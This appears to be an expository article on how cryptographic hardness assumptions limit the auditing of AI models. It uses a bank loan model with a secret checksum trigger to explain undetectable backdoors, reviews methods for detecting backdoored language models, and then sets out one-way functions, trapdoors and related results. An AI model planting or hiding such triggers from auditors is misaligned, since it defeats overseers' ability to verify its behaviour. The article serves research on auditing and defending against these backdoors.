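# Cryptographic hardness assumptions and the limits of efficient AI model auditing

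## What a model audit must establish, and how its limits are stated

In a model audit, an auditor examines an AI model to establish how it behaves before people rely on it. Much of the work is sampling, in which the auditor submits inputs, reads the outputs and infers how the model behaves on other inputs. Sampling is a poor way to detect hidden behaviours, which a model shows only on inputs that meet a condition the auditor does not know. Computer scientists have proved that, for some hidden behaviours, no auditor with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guess whether a model contains one. Most of these proofs rely on cryptographic hardness assumptions, which are widely believed but unproved statements that certain computing problems have no fast solution.

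### A loan model with a secret condition

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual example. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that reads a loan application (name, age, income, address, amount requested) and approves or refuses it. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications that it kept back from the company. But suppose the model also approves any application that meets a secret condition, and changing a few insignificant digits in an application is enough to meet it. The company can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

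A trigger is an input that sets off a hidden behaviour, and the trigger rule is the condition inside the model that determines whether an input is a trigger. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone added deliberately and can produce triggers for. The honest model is the one the agreed training procedure produces, and the altered model is the one with the backdoor.

The simplest trigger rule in the same paper is a checksum. The company picks a secret string of *n* bits. The model computes *n* bits from each application and compares them with the secret. An application that the bank picks without knowing the secret matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 40 that is about one in 1.1 trillion, so a bank that tests a million applications has less than one chance in a million of hitting a trigger. The company, which knows the secret, can make any application match by changing at most 40 of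 the application's bits.

### Five tasks

"Detecting the backdoor" can mean several different things, and a proof that one of them is impossible may leave the others open. The bank might want to:

1. detect that a hidden behaviour exists, which is a yes or no about the whole model;
2. find one trigger;
3. flag a trigger when shown it, as each application arrives;
4. recover the trigger rule;
5. remove the behaviour without finding it.

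*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), an earlier survey, set out three tasks in a fixed order, which were to detect the backdoor, identify its trigger, and then repair the model. This order is natural, but an audit need not follow it, and the tasks are less tightly linked than it suggests. Having a trigger proves that a backdoor exists, provided the bank can tell that the resulting approval is wrong. Knowing the trigger rule lets the bank flag triggers, because it can run the rule on every application. The bank may still be unable to write a trigger itself, since with some rules it is easy to check whether an application satisfies them but hard to produce one that does.

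An auditor can also get evidence of a hidden behaviour without triggering it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it until its internal activations match those of the suspect model on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their test models produces a Voldemort quotation when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses that did not trigger it still scored 3.7 above. This gives a useful hint to an auditor who has only near misses, but it depends on there being prompts similar in meaning to the trigger. It is unclear what the method would detect if the trigger depended on a checksum, since an input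 one bit away from a trigger would look like any other.

The scanner announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) works in the opposite direction, by searching for training examples that the model has memorised, extracting candidate triggers from them and inferring the backdoor from the candidates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

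Flagging is a different problem because the auditor already holds the suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game. An attacker commits to a function *f*, a trigger *x\** is drawn at random, and the attacker then supplies an altered function *f\** that differs from *f* at *x\** but on at most a small share of all inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with *x\**, and must say which. They chose this task because undetectable backdoors were already known to defeat a defender who must judge the model without a particular input to check. A good flagger would help the bank a lot when an application arrives, but not much in finding a trigger beforehand, since the bank would have to run about a trillion applications through it.

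Removing a backdoor may not require detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which works whether or not anybody can see the germs. They use the example of a calculator that gives wrong sums on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe the method briefly: to add *x* and *y*, pick a random number *r*, compute (*x* + *r*) + (*y* − *r*), repeat with new random numbers, and keep the most common answer. Each round makes three calls to the calculator, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time, and with enough rounds the right answer is the most common.

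This method works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. It is much less clear whether creditworthiness has such a structure. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that detecting a malicious input and neutralising it are equivalent defences for classifiers, but not for a certain generative task.

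### What the auditor may look at

A black-box auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a white-box auditor has the full description of the model, including its weights. In the checksum example, a black-box auditor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of detecting the checksum with each query. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box auditor can look at the network's structure and see that part of it compares the input with a stored string.

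Work on audit practice defines levels of access in slightly different ways. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts the ability to fine-tune the model as part of white-box access, and adds "outside-the-box" access for documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure in white-box access, but usually not the training data. The theorems tend to give the auditor more than either definition does, which makes an impossibility result stronger. In the strongest results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the auditor fails even with the weights, the training data and the random choices that the company claims to have used.

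Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, divides black-box evaluators into passive ones, who draw test inputs at random from a fixed distribution, and adaptive ones, who choose each query based on earlier answers. We could conclude little about a determined auditor, who would adapt their queries, from a result that covers only passive evaluators.

### Efficient, negligible, undetectable

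Proving a theorem about "realistic computing power" requires a definition of it. Cryptographers use a security parameter *n* that sets the size of the secrets; in the checksum, *n* is the length of the secret string. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in *n*, with random choices allowed. An auditor who needs *n*³ steps takes a million at *n* = 100 and eight million at *n* = 200. Trying every possible secret takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ at *n* = 100 and 10⁶⁰ at *n* = 200. The definition is crude, since it counts *n*⁵⁰ as efficient. It also describes growth, so on its own it does not determine how large *n* must be for a given bank.

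A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*. The word "eventually" matters because a negligible quantity can be larger than a non-negligible one when *n* is small. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/*n*¹⁰ is not, yet at *n* = 50, 2⁻ⁿ is larger by a factor of almost 90. By *n* = 100, it is smaller by a factor of about ten billion. The definition is chosen so that if a test has a negligible chance of success, running it any polynomial number of times still leaves a negligible chance of succeeding even once. By contrast, an auditor whose test succeeds with probability 1/*n*² can run it *n*² times and expect a success.

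An auditor's advantage measures how well it distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones. It is the difference between the rates at which the auditor flags each kind. An auditor that flags 53% of altered models and 50% of unaltered ones has an advantage of 0.03. If it is equally likely to receive either kind, its verdict is right 51.5% of the time.

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any auditor could have, with no limit on computing power. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over whatever the auditor sees,

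TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

Suppose the auditor sees a single weight, rounded to low, middle or high. Honest training gives these values with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the company's procedure gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions is 0.1, and the auditor achieves it by raising the alarm whenever the weight is high. Srivastava shows that even the best possible auditor errs with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% here. More observations help, but over *m* independent ones the distance is at most 1 − (1 − TV)ᵐ. With ten such weights, the distance is therefore at most 0.65, and the error rate stays above 17%.

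A backdoor can escape detection in two ways. It is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and altered models is small, and then no amount of computing helps. It is computationally undetectable if every efficient auditor has only a negligible advantage at telling them apart, even if the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

A backdoor could be computationally undetectable even at a statistical distance near 1. For example, an honest trainer might start training from 200 truly random bits, while the company computes its 200 bits from a 100-bit secret. The company can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so an auditor with unlimited time could list them all and check whether a given string is among them. An honest string is on the list with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the distance is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet a machine that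 tried a billion billion secrets a second would need about 40,000 years to finish the list. Whether a faster test exists depends on how the company expands its secret into 200 bits, and ruling one out requires a cryptographic assumption.

Most of the theorems concern computational undetectability, but statistically undetectable backdoors also exist. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's slides for MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) course cite one by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa for embedding networks, which turn images into lists of numbers.

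Both definitions compare training procedures, not single files of weights. The company's procedure is undetectable if an efficient auditor cannot reliably tell its models from those the agreed procedure produces. Its models must then be about as accurate as the honest ones, because an efficient auditor can measure accuracy. Undetectability in this sense concerns the first of the bank's tasks, a verdict on the whole model, so it does not by itself rule out flagging or removal.

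### Hard somewhere, or hard on demand

Complexity theory already has a hardness result about checking neural networks, but that result alone is not enough to establish the limits of a model audit. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Given some linear inequalities on the inputs and some on the outputs, the problem is to decide whether any input satisfies the first set while its output satisfies the second. In the bank's case, this could mean deciding whether the model approves any application with an income under 20,000 and a request over 500,000.

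*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this problem is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

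The short proof in this case is a list of which ReLU units are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods settle the question quickly, but *k* units allow 2ᵏ lists. The hardness proof translates 3SAT into a network. 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions, each involving three variables. In the network, small groups of units compute "not" and "or", another group forces the inputs to behave like true and false, and the output reaches its target exactly when all the conditions hold. A fast checker for networks would therefore provide a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP.

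This is a worst-case result. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm answers correctly for every network, but most networks could still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues later proved safety properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units in principle, but their method let them ignore many of the units. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects harsher results, including one for an idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, but acknowledges that these are also worst-case results and do not make every system hard to verify.

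The dishonest company has to produce a hard network, so it needs average-case hardness, which means a way to draw random instances that efficient algorithms fail on, except with small probability. NP-completeness doesn't provide this because it concerns only the worst case. For some problems, mathematicians have found a reduction, a proof that anyone who could solve random instances could also solve the worst ones. Certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are the leading example. One of the white-box constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues rests on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. Another has to assume average-case hardness directly, for the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

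Hard puzzles alone would not be enough, because the company also needs to know their solutions. If it drew a difficult 3SAT puzzle at random and built it into the loan model as the trigger rule, the bank might well be unable to find a trigger, but so would the company, which would then have no trigger to sell. Cryptography studies how to produce a hard puzzle together with its solution, starting from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The company can choose the secret first and then compute the puzzle from it.

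## One-way functions, trapdoors and what is built from them

Multiplication is the usual candidate for a one-way function. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* gives the example of 6,547 × 7,079. Anyone can work out the product on paper, but finding the two factors from 46,346,213 alone would take a person a long time. A computer would find them at once, so multiplication's usefulness as a one-way function depends on how fast factoring gets harder as the numbers get longer.

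### The definition, clause by clause

Reyzin, in *General One-Way and Trapdoor Functions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard definition. A function *f* on strings of bits is one-way if

1. an efficient algorithm computes *f*(*x*) from *x*, and
2. for every efficient algorithm *A*, the probability that *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*), 1ⁿ)) = *f*(*x*) is negligible in *n*, where *x* is a uniformly random string of *n* bits.

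The algorithm *A*, the inverter, receives an output of *f* and tries to find an input that produces it. The probability is over the choice of *x* and any random choices that *A* makes. Each part of the second clause excludes functions that would otherwise wrongly qualify.

First, *x* is random. If the definition asked only that no efficient algorithm could invert *f* on every output, a function could meet it by returning its input unchanged, except when the first half of the input is all zeros, and thoroughly scrambling the second half in that case. This function would reveal a random 100-bit secret, except with a probability of about one in 10¹⁵.

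The definition of a one-way function must also choose the input at random, not the output. For example, a function that appends *n* zeros to its *n*-bit input is easy to invert by deleting the zeros. But a random string of 2*n* bits almost never ends in *n* zeros, so it almost never has a preimage (an input that produces it). If the definition chose outputs at random, every inverter would almost always fail, and this function would wrongly count as one-way.

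The inverter may return any preimage, not only the original *x*. *Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (2026), lecture notes from the National University of Singapore, illustrates why with a function that maps every input to a string of zeros. Nobody could recover *x* from that output, so a definition that required the original *x* would count this function as one-way. Under the actual definition, the function is not one-way, because any input is a valid preimage.

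The definition of a one-way function assumes that the inverter knows the function, because *f* is fixed first and the condition then covers every efficient *A*, including those designed for that *f*. Consider a function that flips the bits of its input at positions given by a secret pattern *s*. Someone who sees one output but doesn't know *s* learns nothing about a random *x*. The function is still not one-way, because the definition also covers an algorithm with *s* written into its code, which can invert the function immediately. Cryptographers have followed the same rule since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A white-box auditor is in much the same position as the inverter, because the weights specify whatever function the model computes.

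An inverter's chance of success must be negligible, not just below 1. Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, illustrates this with multiplication of two whole numbers. If both are random, their product is even three times in four, in which case 2 and half the product are a valid answer. The hard cases, in which both numbers are primes of similar length, make up only about 1/*n*² of the inputs. Goldwasser calls such a function weakly one-way. Andrew Yao showed how to strengthen one by applying it to many independent inputs, so that an inverter has to invert every copy. An inverter that handled the copies separately and failed on each 1% of the time would succeed on all of 2,000 copies about twice in a billion attempts.

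The string 1ⁿ is the number *n* written as *n* ones. The inverter receives it because an efficient algorithm may run only for time polynomial in the length of its input. Without 1ⁿ, the function that returns the length of its input would be one-way, since an inverter given only the few digits of *n* would not have time to write down *n* bits.

The definition concerns only large *n*. Goldwasser points out that a function can satisfy it even if inverting the function on 512-bit inputs is feasible.

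### Squaring modulo 77

A trapdoor function is a one-way function that anyone holding a secret, called the trapdoor, can efficiently invert on any output. The function and its trapdoor must also be efficient to generate together, since a trapdoor that nobody could find would be useless. With a trapdoor function, the company from the loan example can find a preimage even for an output that somebody else picked, whereas with an ordinary one-way function it knows preimages only for outputs it computed itself.

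*Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) builds a trapdoor function from squaring. The owner multiplies two large primes *p* and *q*, publishes the product *N* and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can then apply the function to *x* by squaring *x* and keeping the remainder after dividing by *N*. Rabin's own version used *x*(*x* + *b*) for a published number *b*, which is equivalent. Strictly, this is a family of functions, one for each *N*, and anyone trying to invert one is given *N* along with the output.

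Take *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, so *N* = 77. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves remainder 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can get back from 4 in three steps:

1. Find the square roots of 4 modulo each prime. When a prime leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, as 7 and 11 do, raising the number to the power (*p* + 1)/4 gives one root. Modulo 7 this is 4² = 16, which leaves 2. Modulo 11 it is 4³ = 64, which leaves 9.
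2. Add the negatives. The roots are 2 and 5 modulo 7, and 2 and 9 modulo 11.
3. Combine each root *r* modulo 7 with each root *s* modulo 11 by computing 22*r* + 56*s* modulo 77. This works because 22 leaves 1 on division by 7 and 0 on division by 11, and 56 does the reverse. The four combinations give 2, 9, 68 and 75.

All of these steps are fast even when the primes have hundreds of digits, but someone who knows only *N* cannot do the first one.

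Rabin proved that any method of finding square roots without the primes would also reveal the primes. Suppose an inverter finds square roots modulo 77. We pick a random number, say 9, square it modulo 77 to get 4, and give the inverter only the 4. We then subtract its answer from 9 and use Euclid's algorithm to quickly compute the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the difference and 77.

| Inverter's answer | 9 minus the answer | gcd with 77 | Result |
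|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | a factor |
| 9 | 0 | 77 | nothing learned |
| 68 | −59 | 1 | nothing learned |
| 75 | −66 | 11 | a factor |

The first row works because 9² and 2² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2). Since 77 divides neither bracket alone, each bracket must be divisible by one of 77's two prime factors.

The inverter's only input is 4, and 2, 9, 68 and 75 were all equally likely to be the number squared, so the chance of getting a factor is one half whichever root it returns. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of still having no factor is below one in a million.

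This argument is a reduction. It turns any efficient inverter into an efficient factoring algorithm, so if factoring is hard, inverting is hard too. It does not show that factoring is hard. The reduction only submits numbers to the inverter and uses its answers, so it also covers inverters that nobody has thought of yet. The audit theorems have the same form, with an auditor who could detect the backdoor in place of the inverter. Their proofs use that auditor to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

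Rabin showed that even an algorithm that finds square roots modulo *N* for only one square in a thousand, in *F* steps each time, could be used to factor *N* in about 2,000*F* steps. This was important commercially because a forger who can try many messages by computer needs only 1% of them to be easy to forge.

The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. RSA, the better-known trapdoor function, raises *x* to a fixed power modulo *N*. Anyone who can factor *N* can invert RSA, but nobody has proved that anyone who can invert RSA can factor *N*, so RSA might be easy to break even if factoring is hard.

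### What one-way functions are enough for

Cryptographers define the security of each tool by a game between a challenger and an attacker. The tool is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is at most negligibly better than guessing.

In the game for a pseudorandom generator, the challenger tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the challenger runs the generator on a short random string, called the seed, and gives the attacker the longer output. If it lands tails, the challenger gives the attacker a truly random string of the same length. The attacker has to say which it received. In the earlier example of a statistical distance near 1, the company that expanded a 100-bit secret into 200 bits needed a pseudorandom generator.

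The Blum–Blum–Shub generator starts from a secret square, repeatedly squares it modulo *N*, and outputs one bit of each number, such as the last. Starting at 9 modulo 77, the numbers are 9, 4, 16, 25 and then 9 again, so the output repeats the bits 1, 0, 0, 1. With a large *N*, the cycle is normally far too long to notice.

Doing the same with other functions requires a bit of information about *x* that *f*(*x*) hides. The first bit of *x* may not work, because a one-way function can copy it to the output and still be hard to invert. Goldreich and Levin found a bit that works for every one-way function. They take a random string *r* as long as *x* and check whether *x* has an odd or even number of ones in the positions where *r* has a 1.

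The proof is another reduction. Suppose an algorithm, given *f*(*x*) and *r*, always answered this question correctly. Querying it on the *r* whose only 1 is in position *i* would reveal the *i*-th bit of *x*, so *n* such queries would reveal all of *x*. Now suppose the algorithm is right only 80% of the time. The reduction queries it on a random *r*, then on the same *r* with position *i* flipped. If both answers are right, they differ exactly when the *i*-th bit of *x* is 1. Both are right at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of *r* reveals the bit. The full proof works for any non-negligible advantage over guessing.

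If *f* also never sends two inputs to the same output, then *f*(*x*) followed by the hidden bit is one bit longer than *x* and looks random. Repeatedly setting one bit aside and feeding the rest back in can stretch the output to any polynomial length. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later proved, with much more work, that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator.

A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and an efficient attacker who doesn't know the key cannot distinguish the function from a truly random one, even by querying it on inputs of the attacker's choice. Storing a random function on 100-bit inputs would take a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, whereas the key can be 100 bits long. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such functions from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. Their function runs the generator on the key, keeps the left half of the output if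 the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then repeats the process on the half it kept, using the next input bit. The guarantee holds only while the key is secret, because anyone who reads the key can compute the function and compare the outputs. A pseudorandom function whose key is readable in a model's weights would therefore hide nothing from a white-box auditor.

Digital signatures let the holder of a private key sign messages so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. In a simple scheme based on squaring, the signature on the message 4 is a square root of 4, which anyone can check but only the owner of the primes can find. This scheme is badly broken. A forger can pick 5, square it, and present 25 as a message with the valid signature 5. Worse, the forger can square 9 modulo 77 to get 4, ask the owner to sign 4, and factor 77 if the reply is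 2. This attack uses the reduction from factoring to finding square roots, with the owner finding the roots. Rabin saw the danger and had the signer add a random ending to each message and scramble the result, so that nobody else could choose the number whose root the signer takes.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest made this kind of attack part of the definition. Their attacker may request signatures on any messages, choosing each after seeing the earlier replies, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message.

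Digital signatures do not need a trapdoor. In an early scheme by Leslie Lamport, the signer picks two random strings *a* and *b* and publishes *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). The signer then reveals *a* to sign the bit 0 or *b* to sign the bit 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying *f*, but a forger would have to invert *f*. Each pair can sign only one bit, but later work extended the idea to any number of messages. According to Goldwasser's survey, secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions exist. If a trigger rule checks a signature, anyone can run the rule but only the key's owner can satisfy it. Several audit theorems use this property.

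One-way functions also limit machine learning. In one setting, a learner queries an unknown function that outputs one bit, and then has to predict its value on a fresh random input. If the function is pseudorandom, an efficient learner can do only negligibly better than a coin toss. A learner that did better would distinguish the function from a truly random one, whose value at a new input is a coin toss. Goldwasser says that Kearns and Valiant used this argument to show that no efficient algorithm, even one that chooses its own queries, can learn a class of functions that contains pseudorandom ones.

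*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) proves that even a single artificial neuron can imitate any circuit of *s* gates if it repeatedly reads its input together with its own earlier outputs and adds one more output. The number of steps it needs is proportional to *s*². Learning the neuron's behaviour from final answers alone is therefore hard if one-way functions exist, whereas earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. A learner that sees every intermediate output can learn it efficiently, but an auditor who tries to recover a trigger rule from approvals and refusals is closer to a learner that sees only final answers. The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for the whole class of such neurons, but it does not imply that any particular loan model is hard to learn.

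Generators, pseudorandom functions, signatures and private-key encryption (in which sender and receiver already share a key) all imply one-way functions in return. A generator that stretches *n* bits to *n*² can output only a tiny share of the possible strings, as in the 200-bit example. An algorithm that could invert it would find a seed for a good share of the real outputs but for almost no random strings, and that would win the game. So assuming any one of these tools is no stronger than assuming one-way functions. As far as anyone knows, it is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because a one-way function must be hard to invert on random inputs.

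### What seems to need more

Public-key encryption is the main cryptographic tool that one-way functions alone do not seem to provide. Its security is defined by a game in which an attacker receives the public key, submits two messages, gets back an encryption of one of them and has to say which. The encryption must be randomized, or the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext it received.

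A trapdoor function can be used to encrypt a message. One example is squaring modulo 77, restricted to the 15 squares that share no factor with 77. On this set, each output has exactly one preimage. The number 4, for instance, has four square roots modulo 77, but only 9 is itself a square (of 3). To send the bit 1, the sender picks 9, squares it to get 4, and adds the message to the last bit of 9, which is also 1. The sum is even, so the sender transmits 4 and 0. The receiver uses the factors 7 and 11 to recover 9 from 4, and then uses the last bit of 9 to recover the message. An eavesdropper who cannot factor the modulus cannot find the root and would have to guess its last bit.

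To study whether a cleverer scheme could do this with any one-way function, cryptographers usually look at key agreement. In key agreement, two people with no shared secret, Alice and Bob, exchange public messages and end up with a common key. An eavesdropper, Eve, reads every message and wins if she finds the key. Public-key encryption gives key agreement directly, because Alice can send Bob a key encrypted under Bob's public key.

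In 1974, Ralph Merkle proposed a key agreement protocol that needs only a one-way function. Barak and Mahmoody (2008) describe a simple version in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*. Alice and Bob each pick ten million random numbers between one and a trillion, apply the same public function to them, and publish the results. They almost certainly have a number in common, which they identify from the matching result and use as their key. Eve, an eavesdropper, sees the matching result but has to search for the number, which takes about 500 billion evaluations on average. But her work grows only as the square of theirs, and a polynomial gap is too small to meet cryptography's usual definition of security.

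Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, gave strong evidence that no protocol of this general kind can reach a larger gap. They imagined a world in which everyone can query a box that computes a random function. Their own box shuffled the strings of each length, but the idea is the same. The function is one-way because the only way to find an input that produces a given output is to try inputs. Eve has unlimited computing power but can make only a polynomial number of queries.

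In this world, Alice and Bob can share a secret only through queries that both of them made, so Eve tries to find those queries. After each of Bob's messages, she works out many histories of what he might have done that are consistent with the conversation so far, and sends the queries in them to the box. A query that Bob is likely to have made appears in many of these histories, so she probably makes it too. She does the same for Alice. Once she has all the shared queries, she can guess the key about as well as Alice can.

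Impagliazzo and Rudich's version of the attack needs roughly *n*⁶ queries when Alice and Bob each make *n*. Barak and Mahmoody reduced this to about *n*², which is also the number needed to break Merkle's protocol, so his protocol is as secure as any of its kind. If each honest party makes a billion queries, the attack drops from about 10⁵⁴ queries to about 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors.

Eve needs unlimited computing power only to find the consistent histories, and if P = NP she could find them efficiently. One can therefore describe a world that has one-way functions, generators and signatures but no key agreement, and so no public-key encryption or trapdoor permutations. A trapdoor permutation is a trapdoor function that gives each output exactly one preimage, like squaring on those 15 numbers. Suppose a proof built key agreement from an arbitrary one-way function and treated both the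 function and the attacker as boxes to query. It would also hold in that world, where its conclusion is false, so no such proof exists. *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* notes that most reductions in cryptography are of this black-box type.

The separation does not apply to Rabin's construction because that construction relies on the arithmetic of one particular function. It also does not rule out a proof that uses the one-way function's actual code. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one construction that uses the code, an identification scheme in which people prove that they know a preimage of a published value without revealing it. If public-key encryption exists in our world, then the statement "if one-way functions exist, so does public-key encryption" is trivially true here, which is why Impagliazzo and Rudich had to imagine a different world.

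For audits, the separation means that it matters which assumption a theorem relies on. If someone found a fast factoring algorithm, a limit that requires only one-way functions would still hold as long as some other one-way function remained. There are fewer alternatives for a limit that requires trapdoor functions, because these functions need more hidden structure, which an attacker may find a way to exploit.

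Obfuscation, a still more demanding goal, means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unintelligible. Ideally, having the rewritten program would be no more useful than having black-box access to it, so a white-box auditor would gain nothing from reading the weights. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. In its security test, an attacker submits two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. A challenger obfuscates one of them, and the attacker has to say which. An altered loan model gives different outputs from the honest one on its triggers, so this guarantee does not directly cover the two models, and a proof about backdoors needs further steps.

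Such an obfuscator exists if speed is no concern. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes one that lists all programs of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of the same size therefore have identical obfuscated versions. If P = NP, even this search would be fast, so obfuscation could exist in a world without one-way functions. The hierarchy is therefore not strictly linear, and obfuscation yields public-key encryption only in combination with one-way functions.

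For years, researchers could build efficient obfuscation only from assumptions invented for the purpose. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* derives it from four better-studied assumptions, but requires the underlying problems to stay hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The result does not extend to attackers with quantum computers. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call the existence of quantum-resistant obfuscation the main open question in the area and report that many of the new assumptions behind the lattice-based candidates have turned out to be false.

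## Why the assumptions are believed and why none is proved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Suppose instead that P = NP, and take any function that is easy to compute, such as squaring modulo 77. The question "does 4 have a square root below 77 whose seven binary digits start with 000?" is in NP, because a root of that form is a short proof that the answer is yes. A computer could therefore answer such questions quickly and find a root one digit at a time. The answers are yes for 0, 00, 000, 0000 and 00000, but no for 000000, so the sixth digit is 1. The answer for 0000010 is yes, which gives the root 2. In the same way, *n* questions would be enough to invert any efficient function on *n*-bit inputs, so no function would be one-way.

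### Five worlds

Nobody knows how to derive the cryptographic assumptions from P ≠ NP, which means only that for some NP problem, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described the gap between P ≠ NP and cryptography by listing five worlds we might live in.

| World | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case | Random instances can be hard | One-way functions exist | Public-key encryption exists |
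|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Impagliazzo imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with problems he cannot solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as Gauss needs to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find hard problems but cannot show the class the answers. In Minicrypt, the teacher can set hard problems and know the answers, as the dishonest loan company needs to. In Cryptomania, the teacher can also share the answers with the other pupils by talking in front of Gauss, without Gauss learning them.

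A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible. Most audit theorems would still depend on the assumption that we do not live in Heuristica or Pessiland, and those that use public-key encryption require Cryptomania.

Even in Algorithmica, where P = NP, cryptography might remain secure in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that the effect on cryptography would depend on how fast the new algorithms were. An algorithm that needed *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would take 10²⁰⁰ steps to find a 100-bit secret, far more than trying every possibility would take.

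### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, but AI models had just settled its best-known algebraic counterpart. On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs concern the permanent of a table of numbers, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can calculate the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in the size of the table, but the proofs show that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent.

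The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not settle P versus NP. The proofs cover only circuits that add and multiply, and ordinary computers may be much more powerful because they can also work on the individual bits of a number. For example, we can test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero by evaluating it at a random point, which almost always reveals the answer, but the matching question for circuits of logical ANDs and ORs is NP-complete. Fortnow concluded that P versus NP remained far out of reach for people and machines. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

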